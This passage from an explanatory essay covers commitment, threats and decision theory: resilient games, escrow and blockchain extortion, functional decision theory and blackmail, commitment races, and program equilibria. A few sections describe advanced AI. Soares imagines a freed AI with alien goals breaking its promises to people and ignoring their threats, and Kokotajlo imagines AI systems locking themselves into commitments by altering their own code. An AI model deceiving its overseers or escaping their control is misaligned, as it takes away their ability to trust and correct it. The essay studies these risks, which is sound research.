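In the coin game, suppose player 2 has kept the coin. Player 1 can then choose (0, 1) or annihilation, so both are on the list. One step earlier, player 2 chooses whether to give up the coin. The outcome of giving it up, (1, 0), is on the list because player 2 prefers 0 to annihilation, and (0, 1) stays on because player 2 prefers 1 to 0. Annihilation drops off because player 1 has nothing worse to threaten player 2 with. Player 1 prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1), so player 2 loses the coin.

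We can apply the same method to Alice and Bob, starting with Bob's choice of whether to pay. In the second row of the table, Alice again has an $800 grudge against Bob if he refuses.

| Version of the game | Nobody can commit | Alice commits first | Bob commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has no grudge | Bob refuses and Alice walks away | Bob pays | Bob refuses and Alice walks away |
| Alice has a grudge | Bob pays | Bob pays | Bob pays |

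The game without a grudge is not resilient, because the result depends on whether Alice can commit first. Adding the grudge makes the game fully resilient, but Bob then pays every time. Resilience means that commitments add nothing to the threats players can already make credibly, so a resilient game can still contain threats.

A game can also fail the test because commitment changes the outcome in a way that benefits both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that conditional contracts, in which each player can promise to cooperate if the other does, can produce cooperation in this game.

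### Checking larger games

We can test whether a two-player game of this kind is resilient by running the algorithm twice, once with each player committing first. The running time grows roughly with the number of points in the game tree multiplied by the number of endpoints, which is manageable for a computer.

Checking whether a game is 1-resilient becomes much harder with more players. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that it is NP-hard for games with three players who cannot always see earlier moves, so a fast general method would also provide fast methods for a huge range of other problems that have no known ones. Their proof turns a logic circuit into a game in which player 1 gains from committing exactly when some set of inputs makes the circuit output "true". With no limit on the number of players, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder still. These results concern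 the worst cases, so a designer may still be able to check a particular game, and a threatener may still find a profitable commitment in one.

Landis and Schwartzbach also test two escrow systems, which hold a buyer's money until a sale is complete. In one, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, the buyer and seller of a digital item each put down a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the program checks the item against a digital fingerprint that the seller published beforehand. A buyer who disputes a correct delivery loses the payment and the deposit.

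Suppose the item is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and each deposit is $20. An honest sale leaves the buyer $40 better off. But a seller who commits first can refuse to send the correct item unless the buyer commits to falsely disputing it. The buyer complies, because getting a $100 item for $80 is still better than no sale. The game is therefore not fully resilient, although the attack works only if the seller commits first and the buyer second. The seller gains nothing from the attack, because an honest sale would bring in the same amount. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that an indifferent agent will choose to harm the other, so the attack is closer to spite than to profitable extortion.

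In the other system, by Schwartzbach, an outside judge settles disputes and sometimes makes mistakes. If the seller forced the buyer to make a false complaint, the judge might wrongly side with the buyer. The seller therefore prefers an honest sale, and the game is fully resilient. A designer can sometimes prevent such a threat by making sure the threatener would not benefit if the threat succeeded.

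### Adding more committers

*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains (2023)* left open whether a game that is resilient when many players can commit is always resilient when fewer can. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that it is, by showing that if a few players can use commitments to change the outcome, letting one more player commit last cannot make the game resilient.

A third player who wants to protect the victim of a threat has difficulty doing so if they commit last. The threat might depend on this player doing something harmful if the victim refuses. If the third player commits first, they can promise to do something else, and the threat may fail. If they commit after the threatener and the victim, and the victim has refused, they would have to carry out that promise and be worse off for it, so they would not make it. Because the victim can predict this, the threatener can word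 the original commitment so that the victim has to give in whatever the third player does.

This makes testing a little easier, because a game that passes when everyone can commit, in every possible order, doesn't need to be tested with smaller groups. It also means that a protector who can commit perfectly may be useless if they commit too late.

### Who gets to go first

The model assumes that commitments never fail and that everyone knows the order in which players make them. Real commitment devices often don't meet these assumptions. *Conditional Recall (2025)* mentions that legal contracts are incomplete and costly to enforce, that reputation works only if others can monitor behaviour accurately, and that someone may modify a program after another agent has inspected it. Smart contracts avoid some of these problems, but they can control only what a blockchain can. For example, a smart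 contract can destroy a deposit, but it cannot ruin Bob's business without a reliable connection to the outside world.

*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) describes a theoretical attack on cryptocurrency exchanges that run on blockchains. The miner who will process the next batch of transactions commits to undercutting later miners unless they commit to charging even more. Users then have no cheaper miner to wait for, so they have to pay the first one a monopoly price. Landis and Schwartzbach did not think anyone could carry out this attack on the blockchains of the time, partly because contracts could use only a limited set of instructions.

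Assuming an order of commitment is harder to justify, because the order can decide who wins. A new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine that spies on each side can read the other's orders, and that an enemy has already given orders to strike if the letters call for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then provoke the attack it was meant to deter, while forbidding it would leave Britain undefended. If Britain had committed first, it could have put the enemy in the same position.

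Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, note that Schelling was not entirely clear about whether players commit in turn or at the same time. If they commit simultaneously, many outcomes can be stable.

If Bob commits first, he can lock up his money so that he cannot pay Alice, whatever she does. Her timer could then cost her $500 but gain her nothing, so she has no reason to build it or threaten him. He keeps his $10,000 even though she could have made a perfect commitment a moment later. But his lock has to meet the same requirements as her timer. If he has a spare key, she may threaten him anyway and expect him to use it. If she doesn't hear about the lock before she starts the timer, he loses everything instead of the $1,000 he could have paid.

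## The view that rational agents refuse threats and so do not receive them

Bob's lock protects him because Alice knows he can't pay. If she could tell that he wouldn't pay, he would not need the lock, and she would still have no reason to build the timer. Some decision theorists conclude that a rational agent should choose the policy that does best given that others can predict it. A refusal policy is a rule Bob adopts, before any threat arrives, not to give in to threats. It does well by this standard because an agent who predictably refuses is not worth threatening.

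The difficulty is that Bob has to keep to the policy if Alice threatens him anyway. The rule from the three-step game is that he should pay whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will press the button. Defenders of refusal think this rule is mistaken because it takes the threat as given.

### Choosing a policy

Under causal decision theory, the most popular account of rational choice among philosophers, an agent compares what each available act would bring about and holds everything else fixed. Once Bob reads Alice's message, he cannot affect whether she sent it. If her timer is running, he loses $1,000 by paying or $10,000 by refusing, so he pays.

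The usual test case for this theory is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take it alone, and left it empty otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the contents can no longer change and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The predictor usually predicts this, so most people who take both boxes get $1,000, while most who take only the opaque box get $1,000,000.

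Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend taking one box. They propose that an agent should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor has something like a working copy of the agent's reasoning, so when she imagines deciding differently, she should imagine a different prediction too. She can do this without believing that her choice sends a signal back in time.

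Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) had already described a similar idea, now called updateless decision theory. Dai imagined an AI choosing the output of its own program, knowing that any other program that runs a copy of it will get the same output. If Alice predicts Bob by running a copy of him, he is choosing for the copy as well. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong, *updateless decision theory*, defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, judged by the beliefs it held before it observed anything. By this definition, Bob should answer a threat the way he would have chosen to before he knew whether one would come.

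*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) calls functional decision theory a generalisation of Dai's theory and mentions Gauthier among the philosophers with related ideas. The differences between the two theories matter little for the cases below. "Logical decision theory" is a name for the family of theories that includes both.

Software can choose policies in this way. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a learning agent played Newcomb's problem with $1 in the clear box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. It chose how often to take only the opaque box against predictors of varying accuracy. With these prizes, taking only that box is better when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent consistently found the best policy.

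### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply their theory to a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she expects to get the money. The target then receives a letter saying that the program is running.

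A causal decision theorist pays, since $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she can safely start the program. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, refuses after comparing two possible outputs of her decision function. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and Fiona loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and does not start the program.

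The program is as irrevocable as Alice's timer, so if the letter arrived, refusing would cost Fiona the full $1,000,000. She expects her policy to keep the letter from arriving.

A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends the letter to a refuser, so Yudkowsky and Soares also consider one who makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. A refuser then loses $900 on average, while a payer always loses $1,000. Fiona refuses even when she has the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her.

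If mistakes are common enough, a rational target pays. Paying and refusing are equally good at an error rate of 0.1%, which is the $1,000 demand divided by the $1,000,000 harm. The paper's example rate of 0.011% is presumably a misprint for 0.11%, because 0.011% would cost a refuser only $110 on average, while 0.11% would cost $1,100.

### How accurate the prediction must be

In that calculation the blackmailer sometimes misjudges refusers but never misjudges payers. A real threatener would make both kinds of mistake. Suppose Alice predicts correctly with probability *e*, whether the target would pay or refuse. She threatens only the people she expects to pay, and always carries out the threat if the target refuses. Let *D* be the demand and *H* the harm.

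If Bob's policy is to pay, Alice threatens him with probability *e*, and he loses *eD* on average. If his policy is to refuse, she threatens him only when she misjudges him, and he loses (1 − *e*)*H* on average. Refusing is better when

e / (1 − e) > H / D.

| Case | Demand | Harm | Accuracy above which refusing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks Bob for very little | $10 | $10,000 | 99.9% |
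| Alice's original demand | $1,000 | $10,000 | 90.9% |
| Alice asks for half of Bob's money | $5,000 | $10,000 | 66.7% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |

Refusing threats can require a more accurate predictor than taking one box in Newcomb's problem does. With the usual prizes, taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, because the agent gives up only $1,000 for a better chance at a million. An agent who refuses threats, however, suffers the large loss when the predictor wrongly expects it to give in. Small demands backed by great harm are therefore the hardest to refuse, and a threatener can choose to keep its demand small.

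The prediction must also depend on the target's own policy. If 95% of small firms pay, a gang that expects every small firm to pay will be right about 95% of them without knowing anything about any particular firm, so a firm that quietly adopts a policy of refusing will get the same threats as its neighbours. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a similar predictor, who relies on the past choices of people in the same category. Functional decision theory might still recommend taking one box there, if imagining a different output of your function means imagining that those earlier people chose differently too, but the author finds this rather extravagant.

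*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) puts the point more generally. Which theory earns the most depends on how much the theory an agent follows affects the prediction, from determining it completely to having no effect on it.

### Threateners who do not predict

Some threateners may not predict how their targets will respond. Suppose a share *s* of the people who might threaten Bob threaten everybody and carry out every threat that a target refuses. If Bob refuses threats, he loses *s* × $10,000 on average, even if all the other threateners predict perfectly. If he pays, everyone threatens him and he loses $1,000. He should therefore refuse only if *s* is below 10%. In general, the limit is the demand divided by the harm (*D*/*H*), which is one in a thousand for mechanical blackmail.

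If the others make mistakes, the limit is lower:

s < (eD − (1 − e)H) / (eH − (1 − e)D).

Suppose predictions are right 95% of the time. Bob should then refuse only if fewer than about 4.8% of threateners ignore them and threaten regardless. If 10% do, someone who pays is threatened 95.5% of the time and loses $955 on average, while someone who refuses is threatened 14.5% of the time and loses $1,450 on average.

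Defenders of refusal can answer that threatening everyone is unprofitable if enough people refuse. Alice gains $1,000 from each person who pays and loses $500 on each who doesn't, so she profits only if more than a third of them pay. This helps Bob if refusal is already common, but if he is one of a few refusers among many payers, threatening everyone remains profitable and he suffers for refusing.

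### Refusing after the threat has arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks Fiona's advice is insane. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you, wants only $1, and you are certain you will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He argues that you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed, even if you might not have received the demand had you been the kind of person who refuses. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

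Schwarz also questions whether refusers do better. Among people who have already received a demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if we also count the demands they never receive, and the number of those depends on the people they live among.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent who expected such a case would gladly bind herself in advance to refuse. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is also rational to do it predictably without being bound. This argument resembles Gauthier's early defence of carrying out failed threats, and Lewis's answer applies here too: it can be rational to become a refuser even if refusing is not rational once the letter has come. Functional decision theorists would say that Lewis's answer treats the prediction as settled while the decision is still open, when both come from the same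 function. That is a fair reply while Fiona is choosing a policy, but it is much less convincing when she already knows that the blackmailer predicted her choice wrongly.

The theory also lacks a satisfactory general account of how to reason about what would happen if a function gave a different output, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. A function has only one output for a given input, so asking this about Fiona's function is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Bob therefore has no standard way to work out how far Alice's guess depends on his policy.

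The dispute affects what we call rational more than whether threats occur. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that a target with enough pride would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit. Causal decision theory recommends that he refuse, because that is what he most wants to do, and a blackmailer who can see his pride will leave him alone. Functional decision theory differs in recommending that a target without such pride refuse too.

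### Giving in just rarely enough

If Bob always refuses and Alice misjudges him, he loses everything. He could reduce this loss by sometimes giving in, but rarely enough that threatening him is still unprofitable.

The ultimatum game illustrates the idea. Suppose two players are dividing $100 and the responder thinks $50 each is fair, but the proposer offers $40 and keeps $60. If the responder accepts with a probability of 5/6, the proposer expects 5/6 × $60 = $50, the same as from a fair offer. If the probability is slightly lower, the proposer does worse than by offering a fair split. The responder still gets about $33 on average, but would get nothing by rejecting every unfair offer. An offer of $10 would leave the proposer with $90, so the responder should accept it with a probability just below 5/9.

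A causal decision theorist accepts any positive offer, because the proposer has already made it. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* explains that under logical decision theory, the responder can consider that the proposer may have predicted the response before choosing the offer. In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, which uses the same rule at a tenth of the scale, the responder refuses $4 out of $10 with 17% probability. Ellsberg advised threateners to seem irrational, but a responder known for this rule has a reputation for following a systematic theory. Players may still disagree about what is fair, but under this rule small disagreements lose them little money on average.

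The rule also works for threats. As before, let *g* be the threatener's gain if the target pays and *k* the cost of carrying out the threat. If the target gives in with probability *q*, the threat is unprofitable when

q < k / (g + k).

For Alice, the right side is $500 / $1,500, so Bob can pay almost a third of the time. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average instead of $10,000. His policy then beats always paying when the accuracy is above about 87.5%, down from 90.9%.

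In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer would lose $1,000,000 from publication and stands to gain only $1,000, so the target can pay almost 99.9% of the time and still make the threat unprofitable. Compared with always refusing, this policy reduces the target's average loss if she receives the letter from $1,000,000 to about $2,000. It also reduces how accurately the blackmailer must predict her for the policy to beat always paying, from 99.9% to about 67%. But the blackmailer now has to distinguish someone who pays slightly less than 99.9% of the time from someone who always pays. She could hardly ever do this from past behaviour, so she would need something like direct access to the target's reasoning.

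This policy also requires the target to know roughly what the threatener would gain and lose. If Bob has no idea, refusing every time is safer. It is also safer if the threatener would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, because any chance that Bob gives in would then make the threat worthwhile. Schwarz's objection still applies whenever Bob rolls a refusal, because he must then actually refuse.

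### Boulders

A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car. Drivers' willingness to swerve has no effect on whether boulders roll down hills, so a policy of never swerving would get the driver killed without preventing any rockfalls. A sensible policy of refusing threats therefore has to make an exception for dangers that do not depend on anyone's policy.

Critics point out that threateners could exploit this exception by making themselves more like boulders. Alice might send a machine that cannot listen to Bob, or an employee with no authority to change the terms. She might also avoid finding out whether he would refuse. If Bob gives in to anything that doesn't respond to his policy, Alice has a good reason not to respond to it either.

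Defenders reply that Bob should ask why the boulder is there. If it came loose in the rain, he should swerve. If someone pushed it because drivers swerve, swerving leads to more boulders, and he should treat it as a threat, whether or not the pusher was thinking of him in particular.

This works when Alice builds a machine just for Bob, because she built it hoping he would pay. It works less well when someone sends the same threat to ten thousand strangers. The sender responds to how many of them pay, but one person's policy hardly changes that number. Bob's refusal then prevents threats only if many other targets reason as he does, so that his decision is in effect theirs too. He must also be able to tell a natural boulder from a disguised threat, and a threatener has good reason to make this difficult.

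### No guarantee of kindness

Soares has warned against assuming that agents who reason this way would be kind to everyone else. They take one box in Newcomb's problem because it makes them richer, and they would take both if somebody filled the boxes without predicting their choice.

Soares was writing about people who hope that a powerful AI with alien goals would share some of the world with them in return for being set free. The AI would gain by keeping its promise only if people could read its mind well enough to tell whether it would do so, and would free it only if they saw that it would. If they are guessing, it can break the promise and lose nothing. Soares also thought that such an AI would ignore people's threats to punish it later.

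The same reasoning implies that potential targets have only limited protection. If Alice follows functional decision theory, she leaves Bob alone because she can tell that he would refuse to pay. If she could tell that he would pay, she would threaten him. If she were strong enough to take his money without asking, she would not need to threaten him.

### What the view requires

For the argument to give a threatener a reason not to make a threat, the following conditions have to hold:

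- The target would really refuse after receiving the threat, or would give in too rarely for it to be profitable.
- The threatener can tell this about the particular target.
- A failed threat costs the threatener something. If Alice could bluff for free, she might as well try.
- The threatener acts on the prediction. If Alice has already bound herself to threaten Bob whatever he would do, his policy comes too late to stop her.

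The target also needs a reason to adopt the policy. Always refusing is worthwhile for the target only if *e*/(1 − *e*) exceeds *H*/*D*, and the margin must be wider if some threateners ignore predictions.

If all of these conditions hold, the threatener will not make the threat. The conditions are not necessary, since a lock on Bob's money would have the same effect. They give the threatener no reason to drop a threat that the target has refused, and the calculations assume that it carries out every refused threat.

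## The objection that refusal is only one of several stable outcomes

Refusing threats protects Bob only if Alice takes his policy into account before she decides whether to threaten him. Suppose instead that each writes instructions in advance without knowing the other's. Alice chooses whether to send a threat backed by her irrevocable timer, and Bob chooses how to answer one if it arrives. The table shows what each gains or loses compared with the default outcome, with Alice's result first.

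| | Bob's policy is to give in | Bob's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens | +$1,000, −$1,000 | −$500, −$10,000 |
| Alice makes no threat | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

Extortion is a Nash equilibrium of this game. If Alice threatens Bob and his policy is to give in, she would lose $1,000 by staying silent instead, and he would lose an extra $9,000 by refusing. But peace is also an equilibrium. If Alice makes no threats and Bob's policy is to refuse, she would lose $500 by threatening him, and he would gain nothing by switching to a policy of giving in. We can't tell from the players' rationality alone which outcome to expect.

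The peaceful equilibrium is also the more fragile one. Giving in weakly dominates refusing, because the two policies do equally well if Alice makes no threat, and giving in saves Bob $9,000 if she does. So if he sees even a one-in-a-million chance of a threat, and his policy has no effect on that chance, he should plan to give in. If Alice expects him to reason like this, she will threaten him.

Defenders of refusal would say that Bob's policy does affect whether Alice threatens him. Suppose the probability that Alice threatens someone is *x* if that person would give in and *y* if that person would refuse. Bob loses $1,000*x* on average if he gives in and $10,000*y* if he refuses, so refusing is better when *y* is less than a tenth of *x*. The accuracy condition for refusal is a special case of this. When Alice and Bob choose independently, *x* equals *y*, and refusing cannot be better.

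The refusal view therefore needs an assumption about who adapts to whom. If Alice adapts to Bob's policy, he should refuse to pay, and she will leave him alone. If Bob adapts to Alice's, she should threaten him whatever he says, and he will pay. Bob can argue that he should refuse because Alice will adapt, but Alice can make the same argument about Bob.

### Before and after learning the other side's policy

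Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has developed this objection with advanced AI systems in mind. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni 2023) distinguishes a strategy that is best *ex ante*, given what an agent knows when choosing it, from one that is best *ex post*, given what the others turn out to do.

Suppose Alice believes that four in five people in Bob's position would give in, so she expects to gain $700 on average by committing herself to threaten him. Bob believes that most threateners study their targets carefully, and that a policy of refusing would cut his chance of receiving a threat from 90% to 4%. He therefore expects to lose $400 on average by refusing and $900 by giving in. Alice commits to threatening and Bob commits to refusing, and when they meet, Alice loses $500 and Bob loses $10,000. Both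 would have done better with a different policy, though neither necessarily reasoned badly.

If Alice waits to find out Bob's policy before choosing her own, she loses her chance to influence his. If his policy is to refuse, she has to leave him alone, whereas committing earlier might have persuaded him to adopt a policy of paying.

One answer is that everyone should make fair demands and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are, as in the ultimatum game. DiGiovanni replies that this prevents conflict only if nearly everyone does it or if the other side adapts to those who do. An agent who adopts the fair policy has chosen not to adapt to others, so it can hardly be certain that others will adapt to it.

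Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. One agent's choice is then much weaker evidence about the other's than it would be if they were copies, so an agent has less reason to hope that other capable agents will reason their way to the same policy.

Fair demands are less risky than greedy ones because more kinds of agents accept them. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but objects to treating this as guaranteed.

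### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants to keep going while the other swerves. If neither swerves, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other now has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents that choose purely by expected consequences are both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats however those threats came about, unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. Each therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has learned much.

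As with the lock on Bob's money, the order of commitments here depends on how much each side knew about the other when it committed, not on clock time.

Kokotajlo gives an example in which both sides mean only to defend themselves. Two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to demands above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they eventually meet, they are locked into all-out war.

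The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable standards of fairness, but they can disagree by a lot. Suppose two agents are dividing $100, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, so the first gets about $67 and the second about $33. If each agent is committed to fighting for the standard that favours it, each will think the other is trying to bully it into accepting less than its fair share.

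Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent could make such a stupid commitment, because the race to commit first pushes agents to commit before they have thought of everything, when they may be less wise than they later become. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. If she had been able to make that threat binding, she could have harmed herself.

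Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo pointed out that an AI system could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against and less worried about its reputation. And people do make brutal threats where no authority can restrain them. He was not certain that the problem would be a big one, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on it.

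### Would updateless agents avoid the race?

An updateless agent has less need to rush into commitments, because it can decide later what its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. This helps if the agent would have clashed with another only because it had not yet thought of some impartial compromise.

It does not help when the agents have thought of the compromise but each would prefer to win. DiGiovanni points out that if two updateless agents both ignore what they know about each other's demands, they are again playing simultaneous Chicken. Each will stand firm if it initially believes the other is likely enough to yield, and they may start with different beliefs.

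Defenders answer that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because Bob can read Alice's plans and still do whatever his earlier self would have wanted. That is true, but his earlier self had to decide in advance which discoveries should change his behaviour. If he lets his response depend on Alice's plans, he can avoid a disaster, but she can exploit this by planning to be aggressive. Ignoring her plans gives her less power over him, but he may then crash into someone who was never going to yield.

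No setting is right for every opponent, so his choice depends on what he believes about the people he might meet. Those beliefs are crudest when he chooses early. He can't fully avoid this problem by thinking harder about Alice before he decides, because working out what she is likely to do is already a way of learning about her plans.

More intelligence might not solve the problem either, because cleverer agents can get better at securing a little more for themselves as well as at coordinating. As a Go player improves, it gets easier to beat a fixed opponent but not an equally strong copy of oneself, and bargaining between superintelligent agents could be more like playing the copy. But agents who gamble on others backing down may not last long if they keep meeting others who do the same, so experience could favour more flexible agents.

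### Programs that read each other's code

If the trouble comes from agents not knowing each other's policies, perhaps they could show each other their source code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

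Like conditional smart contracts, such programs can produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and betrays it otherwise. If one player submits CliqueBot, the other does best to submit it too, because CliqueBot would betray any other program and leave that player worse off than mutual cooperation would.

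CliqueBot is brittle because it defects if the other program's code has even one extra space. A more flexible program, DupocBot, searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. Neither program requires an unusual theory of rational choice. DiGiovanni notes that a causal decision theorist could submit one, since the programs affect each other in the ordinary way, by reading each other's code.

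Players in the prisoner's dilemma only need a safe way to reach an outcome they both prefer, but Alice and Bob prefer different outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium in which the players do not randomise is also a program equilibrium, because the players can submit programs that ignore each other's code and always make the equilibrium choices. "Always threaten" paired with "always give in" is therefore a program equilibrium, and so is "never threaten" paired with "always refuse".

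Many other outcomes can be stable too. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) explains that the program equilibria of a game are its individually rational outcomes, those in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Alice's program can hold Bob to a loss of $1,000 by always threatening him, and his can hold her to $0 by always refusing. Any outcome in which Bob loses at most $1,000 and Alice at least breaks even could therefore be stable.

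Some of these arrangements include carried-out threats. Suppose both programs follow a shared random signal. With 40% probability, Alice threatens and Bob pays. With 5% probability, she threatens, he refuses, and she carries out the threat. Otherwise she leaves him alone. Alice gains $375 on average and Bob loses $900. If Bob submits any other program, Alice's program always threatens him, so he loses at least $1,000. If Alice submits any other program, Bob's program always refuses, so she gains nothing. The arrangement is bad, but it is stable because neither can do better by switching programs alone.

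We could pick a winner by letting only one side's program respond to the other's. Bastianello and Ismail mention that Nigel Howard studied such games in 1971, where one player's choice is fixed and the other's depends on it. But this assumes an answer to the question of who adapts to whom, which is what Alice and Bob are fighting over.

### Refusing to read the code

Even if Bob can read Alice's program, he may prefer not to. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni imagines the two are bargaining over a resource and Alice has registered her program on a trusted server. Bob could read it before choosing his own and make sure their demands are compatible.

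But Alice might write her program to demand more from anyone who has looked at it, because a person who checks her demands first is probably planning to accommodate them. Bob then has to choose between looking, which avoids conflict but may get him a worse deal, and committing blindly, which gets him a better deal if Alice's program is compatible. If he is willing to take risks and thinks she will probably yield, he may not look.

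He could instead submit a program that makes an ambitious demand and lowers it if the two programs' demands clash. Alice can anticipate this too and have her program demand more from programs that back down.

This is also a reason to doubt predictions based on Nash equilibrium, because each side may prefer not to learn the strategy it is supposed to respond to. Past behaviour is an imperfect guide to that strategy. Alice may know how Bob acted in smaller disputes, but he had different beliefs about other people then and much less to lose.

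People do sometimes turn down free information for strategic reasons. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) paired laboratory participants and let each choose whether to learn which of two games they were about to play. The experimenters told the other player about this choice before the game began. Participants recognised that staying ignorant could lead the other player to cooperate more, and their choices were consistent with rational behaviour. The experiment did not involve threats, but it gives some evidence that deliberate ignorance is more than a theoretical possibility.

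### Ways to avoid a clash

One proposal is for agents to make more careful commitments. An agent would commit to attacking only if its rival rejects a particular split of the prize, rather than to attacking unless the rival gives up all of it.

Suppose two agents want a prize of $1,000. If only one makes an aggressive commitment, it takes the whole prize. If neither does, they share the prize equally, and if both do, each loses $4,000. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits aggressively one time in nine and expects to gain about $444. Both commit in about one of every 81 encounters. Any split that gives each agent more than $444 is therefore better for both than randomising.

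That still leaves every split from about $445–$555 to $555–$445, and the agents have to choose the same one. They could agree to use the Nash bargaining solution, but if one uses a different standard, their careful commitments may clash too. A procedure with several rounds of offers would be less likely to fail this way. The calculation also assumes that both agents would otherwise expect $444. An agent confident that its rival will back down expects almost $1,000 and has no reason to accept $500.

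The proposal is better suited to a dispute over a prize that neither side owns than to extortion. If Alice offers to leave Bob alone for $500 rather than $1,000, she is still extorting him.

DiGiovanni discusses Yudkowsky's suggestion for agents who disagree about what is fair. Each first proposes the outcome it considers fair. If the other rejects it, the agent makes a series of offers, each worse for itself than the last. Each concession also makes the other side slightly worse off, so neither gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness. They should eventually agree on a deal that wastes some value but is much better than fighting.

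DiGiovanni objects that an agent may refuse to take part in a procedure for avoiding costly conflict. If the agent thinks its rival would otherwise back down, it may worry that the procedure would encourage the rival to demand more. The rival could promise not to, but it would then have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure, which is hard to verify.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, was more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It originally relied on the idea that an agent can resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and made a narrower claim instead, that if two commitments overlap only a little, the proposed solution could keep the overlap from becoming a disaster. Other researchers have looked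 for changes to the game, called safe Pareto improvements, that would make clashes less harmful.

### Private information

A threatener may also carry out a threat because it misjudged what the target stood to lose. Suppose one in ten people in Bob's position has moved most of his money out of reach, so that Alice's button would destroy only $800. That person will refuse to pay $1,000. If Alice demands $700, everyone pays. She demands $1,000 instead because nine in ten people will pay it, which gives her an average of $850 after the cost of carrying out the threat against the tenth.

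When she meets the person with the hidden money, she loses $500 and he loses $800, although both would have preferred a payment of $700. He could tell her how little he has at risk, but everyone else would say the same to get a lower demand, so she has no reason to believe him.

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational states sometimes go to war even though war is costly and there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer. One reason, recounted in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), is that states have private information, such as their military strength, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is that they cannot credibly commit to a peaceful alternative.

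In 2007, Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay challenged part of this account, arguing that two rational states could not go to war merely because each was optimistic about winning. They drew on a result in economics about trade. If someone is eager to sell you an asset, you should suspect that they know something bad about it. Similarly, a state should become less confident of winning when its rival is willing to fight.

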